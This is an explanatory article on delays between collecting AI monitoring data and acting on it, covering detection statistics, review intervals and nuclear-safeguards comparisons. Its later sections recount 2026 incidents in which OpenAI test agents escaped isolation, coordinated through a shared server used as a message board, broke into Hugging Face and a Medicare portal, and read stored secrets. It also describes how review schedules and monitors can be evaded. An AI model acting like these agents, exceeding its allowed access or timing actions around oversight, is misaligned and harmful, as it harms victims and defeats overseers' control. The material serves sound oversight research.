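# Delay between collecting data and acting on it in AI monitoring

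## What monitoring delay is and where it arises

Monitoring artificial intelligence (AI) means collecting data about AI systems, analysing that data and acting on the results. Companies that build AI models, firms that rent out computers, government agencies and editors of public lists of AI accidents all do this. Some learn of an event within seconds and others after many months. *Monitoring delay* is the time from an event to the first action anyone takes because of it.

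A *training run* is the long computation in which a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers, using large amounts of text or other data, until the model performs well. An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, usually under controlled conditions. An *AI agent* is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to work towards a goal in a series of steps with little supervision.

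Concern about monitoring delay goes back at least to 2021, when Whittlestone and Clark argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that governments lacked detailed and timely information about AI. They thought the usual way of getting it, convening experts, was too slow and infrequent, and they wanted governments to build their own means of measuring AI continuously. One of their examples was facial recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades project tested commercial systems from five companies and found that they worked less well for some genders and skin types than for others. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published tests of more than a hundred systems. Each audit described the systems at one moment, but vendors keep updating their products, so Whittlestone and Clark proposed producing a constant stream of results.

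Later work added detail to the scheme. In *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute asked which gaps in existing monitoring a government is well placed to fill. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024), Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop focused on the period after release, arguing that pre-release tests cannot fully predict what a system will do once people use it.

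Definitions of monitoring in this literature often leave out action. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), counts any type of measurement as monitoring. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) defines incident monitoring as collecting data that lets an organisation detect an incident and understand its causes. Neither definition covers the response to a problem, so both leave out some of the longest delays.

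### One event in seven steps

Suppose an accounting firm uses an AI agent to tidy up its software. At 18:00 on a Friday, the agent copies a file to a public web page, and the file contains a working password for the firm's client database. The agent finishes its task a few minutes later, so its developer has nothing left to stop, and only the firm can change the password.

| Step | What happens | Hours since the previous step | Running total |
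|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The event happens | The agent publishes the password, Friday 18:00 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. A system records it | The agent's log reaches the developer in an hourly batch | 1 | 1 |
| 3. A person or system flags it | A scanning program marks the log entry, Saturday 09:00 | 14 | 15 |
| 4. Someone understands it | An analyst opens the alert on Monday and by 11:00 knows that the password works | 50 | 65 |
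| 5. Someone reports it | A manager and a lawyer approve a message to the firm, Tuesday 17:00 | 30 | 95 |
| 6. The recipient reads it | An employee of the firm checks a shared mailbox, Thursday 09:00 | 40 | 135 |
| 7. Someone acts on it | The firm changes the password once the overnight payroll has run, Friday 10:00 | 25 | 160 |

The monitoring delay is 0 + 1 + 14 + 50 + 30 + 40 + 25 = 160 hours, a little under a week. *Detection delay*, the time from the event until a person or system flags it as a problem, is only 15 hours. A scanner that flagged the entry as soon as the log arrived would save at most 14 hours. An analyst on duty at the weekend could save 48 hours, provided that the manager, the lawyer and the firm also answered their messages on Saturday. Whether these delays matter depends on the *response window*, the time from the event until a given action can no longer prevent or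 limit the harm. If a thief copies the database on Sunday, changing the password on Friday does not protect the clients whose records were copied.

The table simplifies real cases, and there is some evidence of problems at nearly every step. Rao and colleagues drew on workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants said that logging is difficult when a system's parts run on many separate machines, which slows the recording. According to the literature that the report reviews, the correct answers an analyst needs to check a model's output often come late, cost a lot or do not exist.

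Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of failures in cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. Detection of those incidents had to wait until someone noticed a problem and reported it.

The law can lengthen the reporting step as well as shorten it. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a paper on finding cases of AI deception from public sources, notes that the EU's AI Act allows between 2 and 15 days for reports of serious incidents, while people handling an emergency may need information within hours or even minutes. Under a 15-day limit, the developer in the example could have waited another eleven days before telling anyone.

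The last step, acting on the data, may be the least prepared. One participant in the NIST workshops found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Without a plan, the time between reading the data and acting on it has no set limit, even if the earlier steps were quick.

Few records would let an outsider reconstruct such a table. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's template for incident reports separately lists the dates an incident started, ended and was detected. A regulator can calculate the detection delay from the start and detection dates, if the company knows them. But the template doesn't define its terms, so "end" could mean the day engineers fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. None of the three dates shows when somebody read the report or acted on it.

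### Who monitors, and what each can see

The developer sees the most because it runs the training, holds its evaluation results and, when it hosts the model, receives users' inputs and the model's outputs. It is also often the only party that can observe an *internal model*, which is a model it trains, tests or uses without releasing.

Sidhu and colleagues describe how developers layer their checks. Fast automated classifiers screen inputs and outputs as the model works, slower and more thorough ones examine the flagged interactions afterwards, and other programs periodically search the accumulated logs. A *blocking check* must finish before an output or action goes ahead. *Delayed review* is the analysis of flagged or sampled activity shortly after it happened, and *retrospective review* is a search of stored logs for events that nobody flagged, or nobody understood, at the time.

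How well developers do this is hard to judge from outside. Sidhu and colleagues read the public safety frameworks of eleven developers and found that about half described a dedicated process for responding to and investigating incidents, though companies' internal practice may be better or worse than what they publish. Even a diligent developer can't see what happens to an output after it leaves the system. For example, a bank that builds the model into its own product knows how the product affected a customer, but the developer may never find out.

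A cloud provider's access to usage data depends on its role. Stein and colleagues give the example of Mistral Large, which the French company Mistral developed and Microsoft hosts on its own servers. Such a host receives and processes the usage data, although users and application developers often expect it to respect their privacy. A provider that only rents servers to a company running its own model knows which machines the customer uses and for how long, but generally knows little about the model's outputs. When people download a model and run it on their own hardware, there are thousands of small hosts, and nobody can easily collect usage data at scale.

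Governments depend mostly on what others tell them. In 2021, Whittlestone and Clark expected officials to test products that any customer could buy. They ruled out privileged access to companies' internal work, which leaves out internal models. *The Closing Window* (2026), which is about governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, asks for much more: mandatory reports of capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, and legal protection for employees who raise the alarm. It argues that without a view into development, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

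Even where the law requires reports, they may not all go to the same office. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that, under the EU's rules, reports on high-risk systems go to national authorities and reports on the largest general-purpose models go to the EU AI Office. Nobody has a mandate to combine the two sets or to publish them.

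Public incident databases record what reaches the news or what volunteers send in. In October 2025, the best known, the AI Incident Database, held 1,200 incidents drawn from 5,300 reports. Mengesha and colleagues judge that such databases catch only a fraction of all harms and favour sudden, dramatic events with coverage in English. The databases can easily miss harm that builds up slowly across many people.

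The *reporting lag*, the time from an incident to its appearance in a regulator's files or a public database, varies widely by subject. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, found a mean of 170 days for incidents with self-driving vehicles and a median of one day for deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) since 2021. A few very late entries can raise a mean while barely changing a median, so the true difference is probably smaller than the gap between these figures. The database's coverage is also weak. Between January 2019 and February 2025 it listed at most four self-driving incidents in any month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions a month to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which requires such reports.

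### Training, usage and incident data

*Data on training* describe how a developer makes a model, whereas "training data" normally means the material from which the model learns. One example is a *compute report*, which notifies an authority of how much computation a training run has used or will use. The report gives the run's total in FLOPs, each of which is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. Compute is natural to ask about because the general-purpose models behind today's AI products take a great deal of data and computation to produce, as Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) explain in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. GovAI's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* recommended a voluntary trial in which leading developers would tell a government office, before and during release, how much compute certain new models need and how they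 perform on evaluations.

*Usage data* describe what people do with a finished model and what the model does in response. The agent's log in the example above is usage data, with one entry per action. Governments would more likely want totals. Stein and colleagues suggest figures such as the volume of requests from each industry, which could show that a critical sector depends heavily on a few systems.

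*Incident data* describe AI incidents, which are events where an AI system causes harm or, by some definitions, nearly does. For example, a company testing self-driving cars on California's public roads must file a collision report within ten days of a crash.

The three kinds of data become available at different points in a model's life. A compute report can exist before anyone outside the company uses the model. Usage data begin with the first user, who may be one of the developer's own engineers, and an incident report can be written only after something goes wrong. Stein and colleagues want governments to link incident data to usage data, since people can learn little from a complaint about one bad answer until they know how many similar answers the model gave without a complaint.

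### Response time, sampling and storage

Three other lengths of time are easy to confuse with monitoring delay. *Response time* is how long a model takes to answer. A model can reply in half a second while its developer takes a month to notice that the replies are dangerous. Monitoring delay does matter more with a fast agent, which can take more actions before anyone intervenes.

The *interval between samples* is the time between a monitor's measurements. For example, a power meter may take a reading every minute but send its readings only once a week. The monitor's *data age*, the time since its newest information was created, then reaches a full week just before each delivery, despite the one-minute interval. An analyst who opens the file ten days later adds another ten days. Participants in the NIST workshops thought practitioners already make too little use of their telemetry, the measurements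 that chips, data centres or software send automatically and continuously. A shorter interval would only give them more telemetry.

*Storage time* is how long an organisation keeps its logs. It limits how far back a search can reach but does not affect how soon anyone looks. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly deletes forty appointments on 2 March. The system logs each deletion in under a second, but nobody reads the log until 9 June, when an engineer searches it after a patient complains. The detection delay is 99 days. If the hospital had kept its logs for only thirty days, the engineer would have found no record of the deletions.

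Deepfakes show a similar delay over a longer period. Abraham and colleagues reviewed 296 deepfake incidents in the AI Incident Database, from March 2017 to September 2025. Raw counts stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. After correcting for media attention and the spread of deepfake tools, the researchers placed the turning point in March 2022. They published that finding in April 2026, four years later. Part of the wait was unavoidable, because it takes more months of data to tell a lasting rise from a temporary one. But the typical entry since 2021 followed its event by one day, so faster collection could have shortened the delay very little.

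## How fast a monitor must be to matter

A finding can prevent harm only if someone acts on it before the response window closes:

detection delay + analysis and response time < response window

Analysis and response time runs from the flag to the action. It made up 145 of the 160 hours when the accounting firm's agent published a password.

Suppose an AI agent breaks into another company's network and needs 13 hours to get from the first computer to the customer records. The escalation took about that long when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. If the agent's developer needs 6 hours to understand an alert and cut the agent off, someone has to notice the break-in within 7 hours of its start to keep the agent from reaching the records.

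These estimates assume that a break-in is equally likely to begin at any time and that every review of the logs catches any break-in already under way. With hourly reviews, a review comes within an hour of the break-in's start, so the developer always stops it. With daily reviews, the developer stops the break-in only if it began in the 7 hours before the review, a chance of 7 in 24, or 29%. With weekly reviews, the chance is 7 in 168, or 4%. In general, the chance is the response window minus the analysis and response time, divided by the interval between reviews, up to a maximum of 100%.

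| Interval between reviews | 6 hours to analyse and respond | 10 hours | 14 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| One day | 29% | 13% | 0% |
| One week | 4% | 2% | 0% |

If analysis and response take 14 hours, collecting data faster does not help, because the records are gone before anyone can act, even on an instant alert. The developer would have to shorten the response first.

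The example overstates the reviewers' chances of catching a break-in. If each review misses half of all break-ins, the daily reviewer's chance falls to 15%. Hourly reviewers get seven tries in the seven hours, so they would miss only one break-in in 128 if the misses were independent. But a scanner that doesn't recognise a method of attack will probably miss it every time. An attacker who knows the schedule can also begin just after a review, and then the next review can catch the break-in only if it comes less than seven hours later.

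Some windows may be far shorter. In *Governing at Machine Speed*, Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026) cite the security company CrowdStrike, which recorded an intruder using AI to move between computers in a network in 27 seconds. They argue that nobody can read an alert, judge it and withdraw access in that time. The figure is second-hand, and an attack rarely ends when the intruder reaches another computer, so a person might still limit the damage. The same paper cites a survey in which half of organisations could not produce a complete record of access to their AI systems within one business day, and an analyst who has to wait a day for that record would miss a 13-hour window.

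### How the cost of delay grows

If harm accumulates at a steady rate, its total is proportional to the delay. An AI system that wrongly rejects 20 benefit claims a day will have rejected 200 after ten days and 400 after twenty.

Other harms grow faster the larger they already are. A malicious program that spreads between computers might double the number infected every six hours. If T is the doubling time, a delay of d multiplies the harm by 2^(d/T). After 24 hours there are 16 infected computers for each one at the start, and after 48 hours there are 256. Acting at 24 hours instead of 48 therefore avoids 94% of the infections. The doubling stops once the program runs out of vulnerable computers, and after that another day's delay adds few infections.

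Some harm happens almost all at once, which makes an average harm per hour of delay meaningless. The published password does the accounting firm's clients no harm until a thief uses it, but a few minutes later the thief may have everything.

### Data age

The first part of the delay is data age, which is how old the monitor's newest information is. *Age of Information* (Yates, Sun and colleagues, 2020) surveys network research on data age, a field that began with work on safety messages between cars.

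For reports at regular intervals, the average is easy to derive. Suppose a developer sends a regulator a summary of its systems' current state every I hours, and each summary takes D hours to arrive. On arrival the information is already D hours old. Its age then rises by one hour every hour until the next summary arrives, by which point it is I + D hours old. As the rise is steady, the average lies halfway between the two:

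average data age = (D + I + D) / 2 = I/2 + D

With daily summaries that take 2 hours to arrive, the regulator's information is 14 hours old on average and 26 hours old at worst. Hourly summaries would cut the average to 2.5 hours. Sending one every minute would save only another half hour, because the 2-hour delay would remain.

The formula also gives the average time between a randomly timed event and the regulator receiving a record of it. If the regulator relies on these reports, its average detection delay can't be shorter than that.

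Irregular reports make the data older on average. The general formula in Yates and colleagues' survey depends on the average of the squared intervals between reports, so long gaps count heavily. If the gaps alternate between 1 hour and 47 hours, the regulator still gets one report a day on average, but the average age of its data is about 23 hours plus the transmission delay, compared with 12 hours plus the delay for evenly spaced reports. This is because a regulator who looks at a random moment will usually look during a long gap.

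More frequent updates can also make data older if they arrive faster than the recipient can process them. A team that can check 100 alerts a day but receives 120 will have 600 waiting after 30 days, which is six days' work. Yates and colleagues describe two remedies, which are sending fewer updates and discarding an old update when a newer one arrives. Discarding works for power readings, since each new reading replaces the previous one. It would be a mistake with alerts, because the discarded alert might be the only one about a theft.

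### Speed and false alarms

Even with fresh data, someone has to decide whether an unusual reading indicates a problem. Suppose a company counts how often its agents ask for files unrelated to their tasks. The hourly count varies for harmless reasons, and the *standard deviation* measures how far it typically is from its average. If a problem raises the average by one standard deviation, a single hourly count isn't enough to detect it, because about one in six ordinary hours has a count at least as high as the new average.

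The statistician E. S. Page published a method for such cases in 1954, the *cumulative sum* or CUSUM test. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, explain how it works. The test keeps a running score. Each new reading x adds the logarithm of a ratio, namely how likely that reading is after the change divided by how likely it is before. If the total falls below zero, the test resets it to zero:

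new score = max(0, old score + ln(f₁(x) / f₀(x)))

Here f₀ describes the readings before the change and f₁ the readings after it. The alarm sounds when the score reaches a chosen level.

For a rise of one standard deviation in readings that follow a bell curve, the added term is x − 0.5, where x is the number of standard deviations above the old average. Readings of 0.3, −0.8, 1.6, 0.9 and 2.1 produce scores of 0, 0, 1.1, 1.5 and 3.1. With an alarm level of 3, the fifth reading would trigger the alarm, although several of the readings are unremarkable on their own.

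A higher alarm level means fewer false alarms and a longer wait. When false alarms are rare, the best achievable average delay, which CUSUM approaches, is roughly:

delay in observations ≈ ln(mean observations between false alarms) / information per observation

The information per observation is the average amount each reading adds to the score after the change, measured in *nats*, a unit of evidence based on natural logarithms. A rise of one standard deviation provides 0.5 nats per observation. If the company accepts a false alarm every 1,000 observations, the delay is ln(1,000) / 0.5, or about 14 observations. With a false alarm every 10,000 observations, it is about 18.

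Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore requires only four or five more observations. Weak signals take many more observations to detect, because the information in each one depends on the square of the shift. A rise of half a standard deviation provides 0.125 nats per observation, so detecting it takes 55 observations instead of 14.

The formula is an approximation. For a standard CUSUM chart that sounds a false alarm every 465 observations on average, it predicts that detecting a rise of one standard deviation takes 12.3 observations. SigmaXL, which sells statistics software, gives a computed value of 10.4.

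The time it takes to collect enough observations depends on the sampling rate. In one simulated run by Xie and colleagues, the test needed 60 samples to detect a small change. They point out that this would take two months at one sample a day, but one second at 60 samples a second. For the company with hourly counts, 14 observations take 14 hours, which is longer than the 13-hour window in the break-in example.

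Counting every ten minutes instead of every hour may not help much. Six ten-minute counts contain the same requests as one hourly count, so each provides roughly a sixth of the information, and the delay in hours stays about the same. To detect the change sooner, the company needs new evidence, such as which files the agents asked for. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) reports a gain from adding evidence. In its experiment, a question-answering model began to receive questions too hard for it. Human labels of right and wrong answers were scarce, and adding labels from another AI model significantly shortened the average time to an alarm. More accurate labelling models gave tighter estimates of the error rate.

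### Why AI data break the formula

The formula assumes that observations are independent, that the patterns of readings before and after the change are known, and that the change is sudden and lasting. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) explains why these assumptions often fail for language models. A model's reply depends on the conversation so far, and users adapt their next questions to the last answer. Developers update models, and the documents and tools they use also change. An alarm might therefore reflect a new group of customers rather than a fault in the model.

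Two experiments give an idea of how large the gap between theory and practice can be. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) tried to detect when a model starts making things up. He used 2,700 generated texts in which people had marked the unsupported passages, 943 of which contained at least one. With a false alarm every 100 *tokens* (words or parts of words), the shortest possible average delay is 1.3 tokens according to the formula. His best detectors took an average of 11 to 13 tokens in the cases they caught, which were fewer than a third. When he included the misses, the average delay was 56 to 66 tokens.

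An average invented passage lasts about 11 tokens, so a correct alarm may often come after the passage has ended. The false-alarm rate is also high for practical use, at roughly one per accurate text for the test's typical length of about 120 tokens. Itkin attributes most of the gap between his detector's delay and the 1.3-token limit to the detector, which extracts less than a quarter of the information he estimates the data contain. That estimate relies on a simple bell-curve model of the data, and a detector built on the same model took 41 tokens, so the limit is uncertain.

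Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested CUSUM and four other detectors on 100-turn conversations in which a model had to keep track of, for example, a budget or a warehouse's stock. When the model saw the full conversation, its accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns. The detectors monitored signs of quality, such as whether repeated answers agreed, but none gave a reliable early warning across models. Repeated answers became more similar as accuracy fell, since a model can give the same wrong answer each time.

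Detection was harder because the main version of the monitor averaged the last twenty readings, so it produced its first value at about the time the collapse was complete. Replacing the conversation history with a verified summary of the current state helped far more than any detector. In Şenol's tests, this change kept accuracy 0.52 to 0.59 higher. The summary came from a program that always had the right answer. Real systems rarely have such a program, so the gain is an upper limit.

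### Nuclear inspections and the search for a known window

In the break-in example, the developer knows it has 13 hours. People who run real monitors seldom know their response window, but nuclear inspectors have an estimate of theirs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. Its 2001 glossary lists *conversion times*, the time a state would need to turn each kind of material into the metal parts of a bomb, and says that the time allowed for detection should roughly match them. The resulting detection goals determine how often inspectors visit.

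| Material | Estimated conversion time | Goal for detecting diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unused fuel or other compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in fuel that has been in a reactor | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The IAEA allows longer periods in states where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity. It usually limits the probability of a false alarm in its accounting tests to 5% or less, because inspectors must investigate every discrepancy.

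The goals don't always satisfy the condition for prevention. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, finds the estimate of 7 to 10 days reasonable, since the laboratory at Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. A one-month goal is too long for that window. He also argues that even if inspectors noticed a diversion at once, the agency would not have time to write its report and pass it to the UN Security Council before the parts were ready. The 14-hour response in the break-in example has the same problem.

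Cochran's argument is strongest for a state that has prepared everything else in advance, as the IAEA assumes. A state that still has to build its workshops would take longer, and conversion times exclude transport and final assembly. Even a late discovery might discourage the next attempt. In the 2022 edition of its glossary, the IAEA expects the risk of early detection to deter states, although it calls the effect "essentially non-quantifiable". Specialists have long disagreed about how much speed matters. In *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards*, Jennekens and Lovett (1989) reported a wide range of views on whether to focus on detecting diversions faster or on detecting smaller ones.

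AI has no comparable table of conversion times. The nuclear estimates rest on physical processes that change slowly and on a known quantity of material, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, below which the IAEA considers a bomb unlikely. For AI, the 27 seconds CrowdStrike recorded and the 13 hours in the break-in example differ by a factor of about 1,700, even though both concern intruders in computer networks. The time also depends on the model and the victim's defences, which can both change within months. A thief who copies a finished model doesn't have to convert it and needs only computers powerful enough to run it.

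Some AI activities have a fairly predictable length. If a training run will take three months, a weekly report leaves time to stop it. But the model could do harm before the run ends if its developer uses an early version internally, so the length of the run only shows how long officials have to prevent the model from being finished. A monitor could estimate a separate window for each kind of event and revise it after every incident. The 2022 glossary does part of this for nuclear material by defining detection time as an estimate of the time available to detect a particular step toward a weapon.

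### What late data can still do

People can use a finding to stop an event, limit it, repair the damage or write rules for the future, and each use has its own deadline. A blocking check could have stopped the accounting firm's agent from publishing the password only if it finished before the file left the firm. The firm had until the thief arrived on Sunday to limit the event. After that, it could still repair some of the damage by warning clients to watch for fraud. Months later, the firm or the developer could use the log to write a rule against agents posting files on public pages.

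Late data therefore remain useful for repair and learning. They may even be better for learning, because an analyst who looks back can compare readings from before and after a change, while a live monitor has to decide before most of the later readings exist. Xie and colleagues treat detecting a change as soon as possible as a separate problem from finding out afterwards when it happened. The deepfake study, which looked back in this way, came too late for the early victims, but lawmakers can still use it.

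Monitoring data can also arrive too late to repair harm or learn from it. A hospital whose agent deleted forty appointments can still rebook the patients a week later, but if it takes much longer, some of them may have needed emergency care. Lessons are also less useful if developers have already replaced the model, or if a legislature has just passed a law that it won't reopen for years.

### The case against speed

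Faster monitoring has drawbacks, and false alarms are the easiest to calculate. If a company checks a system every hour, accepts a false alarm every 1,000 hours and has one real emergency a year, it will get about nine false alarms for each real emergency. With a hundred such systems, it will get more than two false alarms a day, and staff who see that many tend to stop taking them seriously.

Acting too early can also do damage. A hospital that switches off its scheduling agent after a false alarm may lose a day of appointments. An early incident report may be wrong about the cause, and a regulator who acts on it could make other hospitals disable a system that works. Waiting for another day's data would avoid some of these mistakes.

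These objections are strongest when the only response is drastic. Xie lists several options for a company: recalibrating the system, falling back on another one, auditing it, asking a person to review the case or suspending a single feature. The company can match the response to the strength of the evidence by giving the CUSUM test two alarm levels. After a rise of one standard deviation, the test takes about 9 observations to reach a level that allows one false alarm every 100 observations. This alarm could trigger a minor, reversible response, such as saving the logs and making the agent ask before each action. The company could wait to suspend the agent until the test reaches the higher level, which allows one false alarm every 10,000 observations and takes about 18 observations to reach.

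This doesn't help if the window closes before the first 9 observations arrive, or if even the mild response is expensive. For windows of seconds, Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi propose software that would permit, change or block each action in under a tenth of a second and refer unclear cases to a person, but they have not tested it in use. Because the software would decide on every action, even a small error rate could block a lot of legitimate work. At one mistake per thousand decisions, an agent that takes 5,000 actions a day would face five wrong decisions daily.

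## Two OpenAI incidents of 2026, timed step by step

In the summer of 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests broke into Hugging Face and into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Few AI incidents have left such detailed records. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, including a table that lists many of the events to the minute. For the Medicare case, the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, used to compile a timeline. Times in OpenAI's table are in Coordinated Universal Time, and those in the Medicare timeline are in Australian Eastern Standard Time, which is ten hours ahead.

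### Hugging Face: 55 days from first sighting to explanation

OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the open internet and apart from one another, but on 26 May some of them got onto the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed unapproved internet access and saw an agent using a shared software server as a message board. OpenAI doesn't mention any response to these findings. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, quote the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

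The next warning came 32 days later, on 27 June, when a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and worked out that agents in the test were using the server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary.

The agents carried on for another week. Late on 4 July their heavy use of the server caused an outage, and the next day responders found signs that someone had gained administrator access to it. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials, 40 days after the first sighting. OpenAI records no earlier step to restrain the agents.

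The shutdown was short and partial. Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 on 5 July and had a rebuilt server online by 01:16 the next morning. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online.

OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at that time, or did not see the significance of agents communicating. But the company's 27 June responders had identified the board eight days earlier.

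The intrusion into Hugging Face's systems ran from 11 to 13 July. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. OpenAI lists no alert of its own during those three days. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data.

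At 12:03 on 19 July, a security tool at OpenAI again flagged unusual activity. Less than three hours later, the agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys. This time responders began stopping the tests, but not until 17:37.

The alert concerned agents operating inside OpenAI's own network, in a series of events separate from those involving Hugging Face. The connection emerged on 20 July, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had come across the name of OpenAI's server. If the agents had not triggered the alert on 19 July, OpenAI might have needed much longer to discover the connection.

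This explanation came 55 days after the first sighting of internet access. The failures occurred at different points in the seven steps from the accounting firm's example. In May, people saw the problem, but OpenAI records no report to anyone who could stop the tests. On 27 June, responders had an alert and most of the explanation but made the wrong decision. On 5 July, they acted on the server but let the same kind of agents resume work two days later.

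Detection failed only from 8 July until the end of the intrusion. Even then, OpenAI had the data in its records, which it later used to reconstruct the attack. Missing information mattered mainly after 16 July, when each company held evidence that the other needed.

Faster alerts could still have helped. On 19 July responders took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests, close to the six hours assumed in the break-in example. If the same team had got an alert when the agents first ran commands at Hugging Face, it could have intervened with about seven hours to spare. But a team that made the same decision as the on-call staff on 27 June would have let the agents continue, however early the alert came.

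It remains unclear why the staff decided that way. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. The remedy depends on that reasoning. If the on-call staff misjudged the danger, training might help, but if they lacked the authority to halt an expensive test, the company would have to change who makes that decision.

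### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI let three outsiders examine part of the record. They spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. Two worked for METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, and one worked for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they estimated was worth roughly $400,000.

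Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Around 700 of them took part in the attack. By the afternoon of 11 July, roughly 60% of the traffic on the message board was about Hugging Face.

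Many warning signs appeared early. Within a few hours of the first message on the main board, more than 50 agents had joined and posted over a thousand messages. According to OpenAI's table, the first message after the server's rebuild was posted at 16:01 on 8 July, and agents first extracted internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July. Anyone reading the board would have had about two and a half days to act before that extraction.

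The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many ended at once. Neither they nor OpenAI credits any employee with stopping it.

Their review has limits, most of which they state themselves. OpenAI chose the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. They had about 1,300 extremely long records of individual agents' work, so they left much of the reading to AI agents that they call often unreliable. The review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, its planned fixes or the earlier incidents in training. It therefore supports OpenAI's account of the attack week, but the company is the only source for what staff saw in May, what they decided on 27 June and how they made the connection on 20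 July.

The investigators published on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. METR wants outside investigators to look into root causes as well, such as whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that such an investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower first inquiry could give other parties the basic facts sooner.

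### Would OpenAI's usual safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its commercial products would have detected the attack. It ran the hacking test without those safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities.

The best evidence for the claim comes from a blocking check that OpenAI offers to customers, in which a second model reviews an agent's riskier actions. After the attack, OpenAI ran this reviewer on records from the incident and reported that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every record tested. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary. It has since introduced monitoring that examines agents' written reasoning, and says this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

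OpenAI ran these tests itself and already knew what the attack looked like. It gives no false-alarm rate for either system, so readers can't tell how many harmless actions the systems would have flagged on an ordinary day. A detector improved with a particular attack in mind will also tend to do better on that attack than on new ones.

OpenAI also says that its filters against dangerous hacking requests would have marked the models' answers in the test as unsafe. This part of the claim is even weaker, because the test consisted of hacking tasks. Such a filter could flag an agent doing its assigned work as readily as one attacking Hugging Face, so responders would learn little from the alarm.

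Someone would also have had to act on an alert a day in advance. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. If that rule had applied on 27 June, staff should have paused the test, because the alert was genuine.

### Medicare: 83 days before the victim was told

Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got past the blocks on the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved non-public data. Accounts of the incident give two dates because it was still 18 June in the United States.

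Nobody at OpenAI noticed the access at the time. The company found it during a wider search for misbehaving models, which it began after the Hugging Face attack, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Its security team had documented the access by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. Cybernews' *OpenAI agent hacks another Australian government system* dates the discovery to 11 August, which may be the same day in American time.

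Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI's retrospective review covered 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of logs and used 7,000 specialised AI chips, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations. The records of the Medicare access had existed since June, but nobody had a reason to pay for such a search until the Hugging Face attack. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the breach might otherwise have gone undetected.

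Another 29 days passed before OpenAI told the Australians. At 02:42 on 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address the public can use to report security problems. The email described a vulnerability and offered a briefing.

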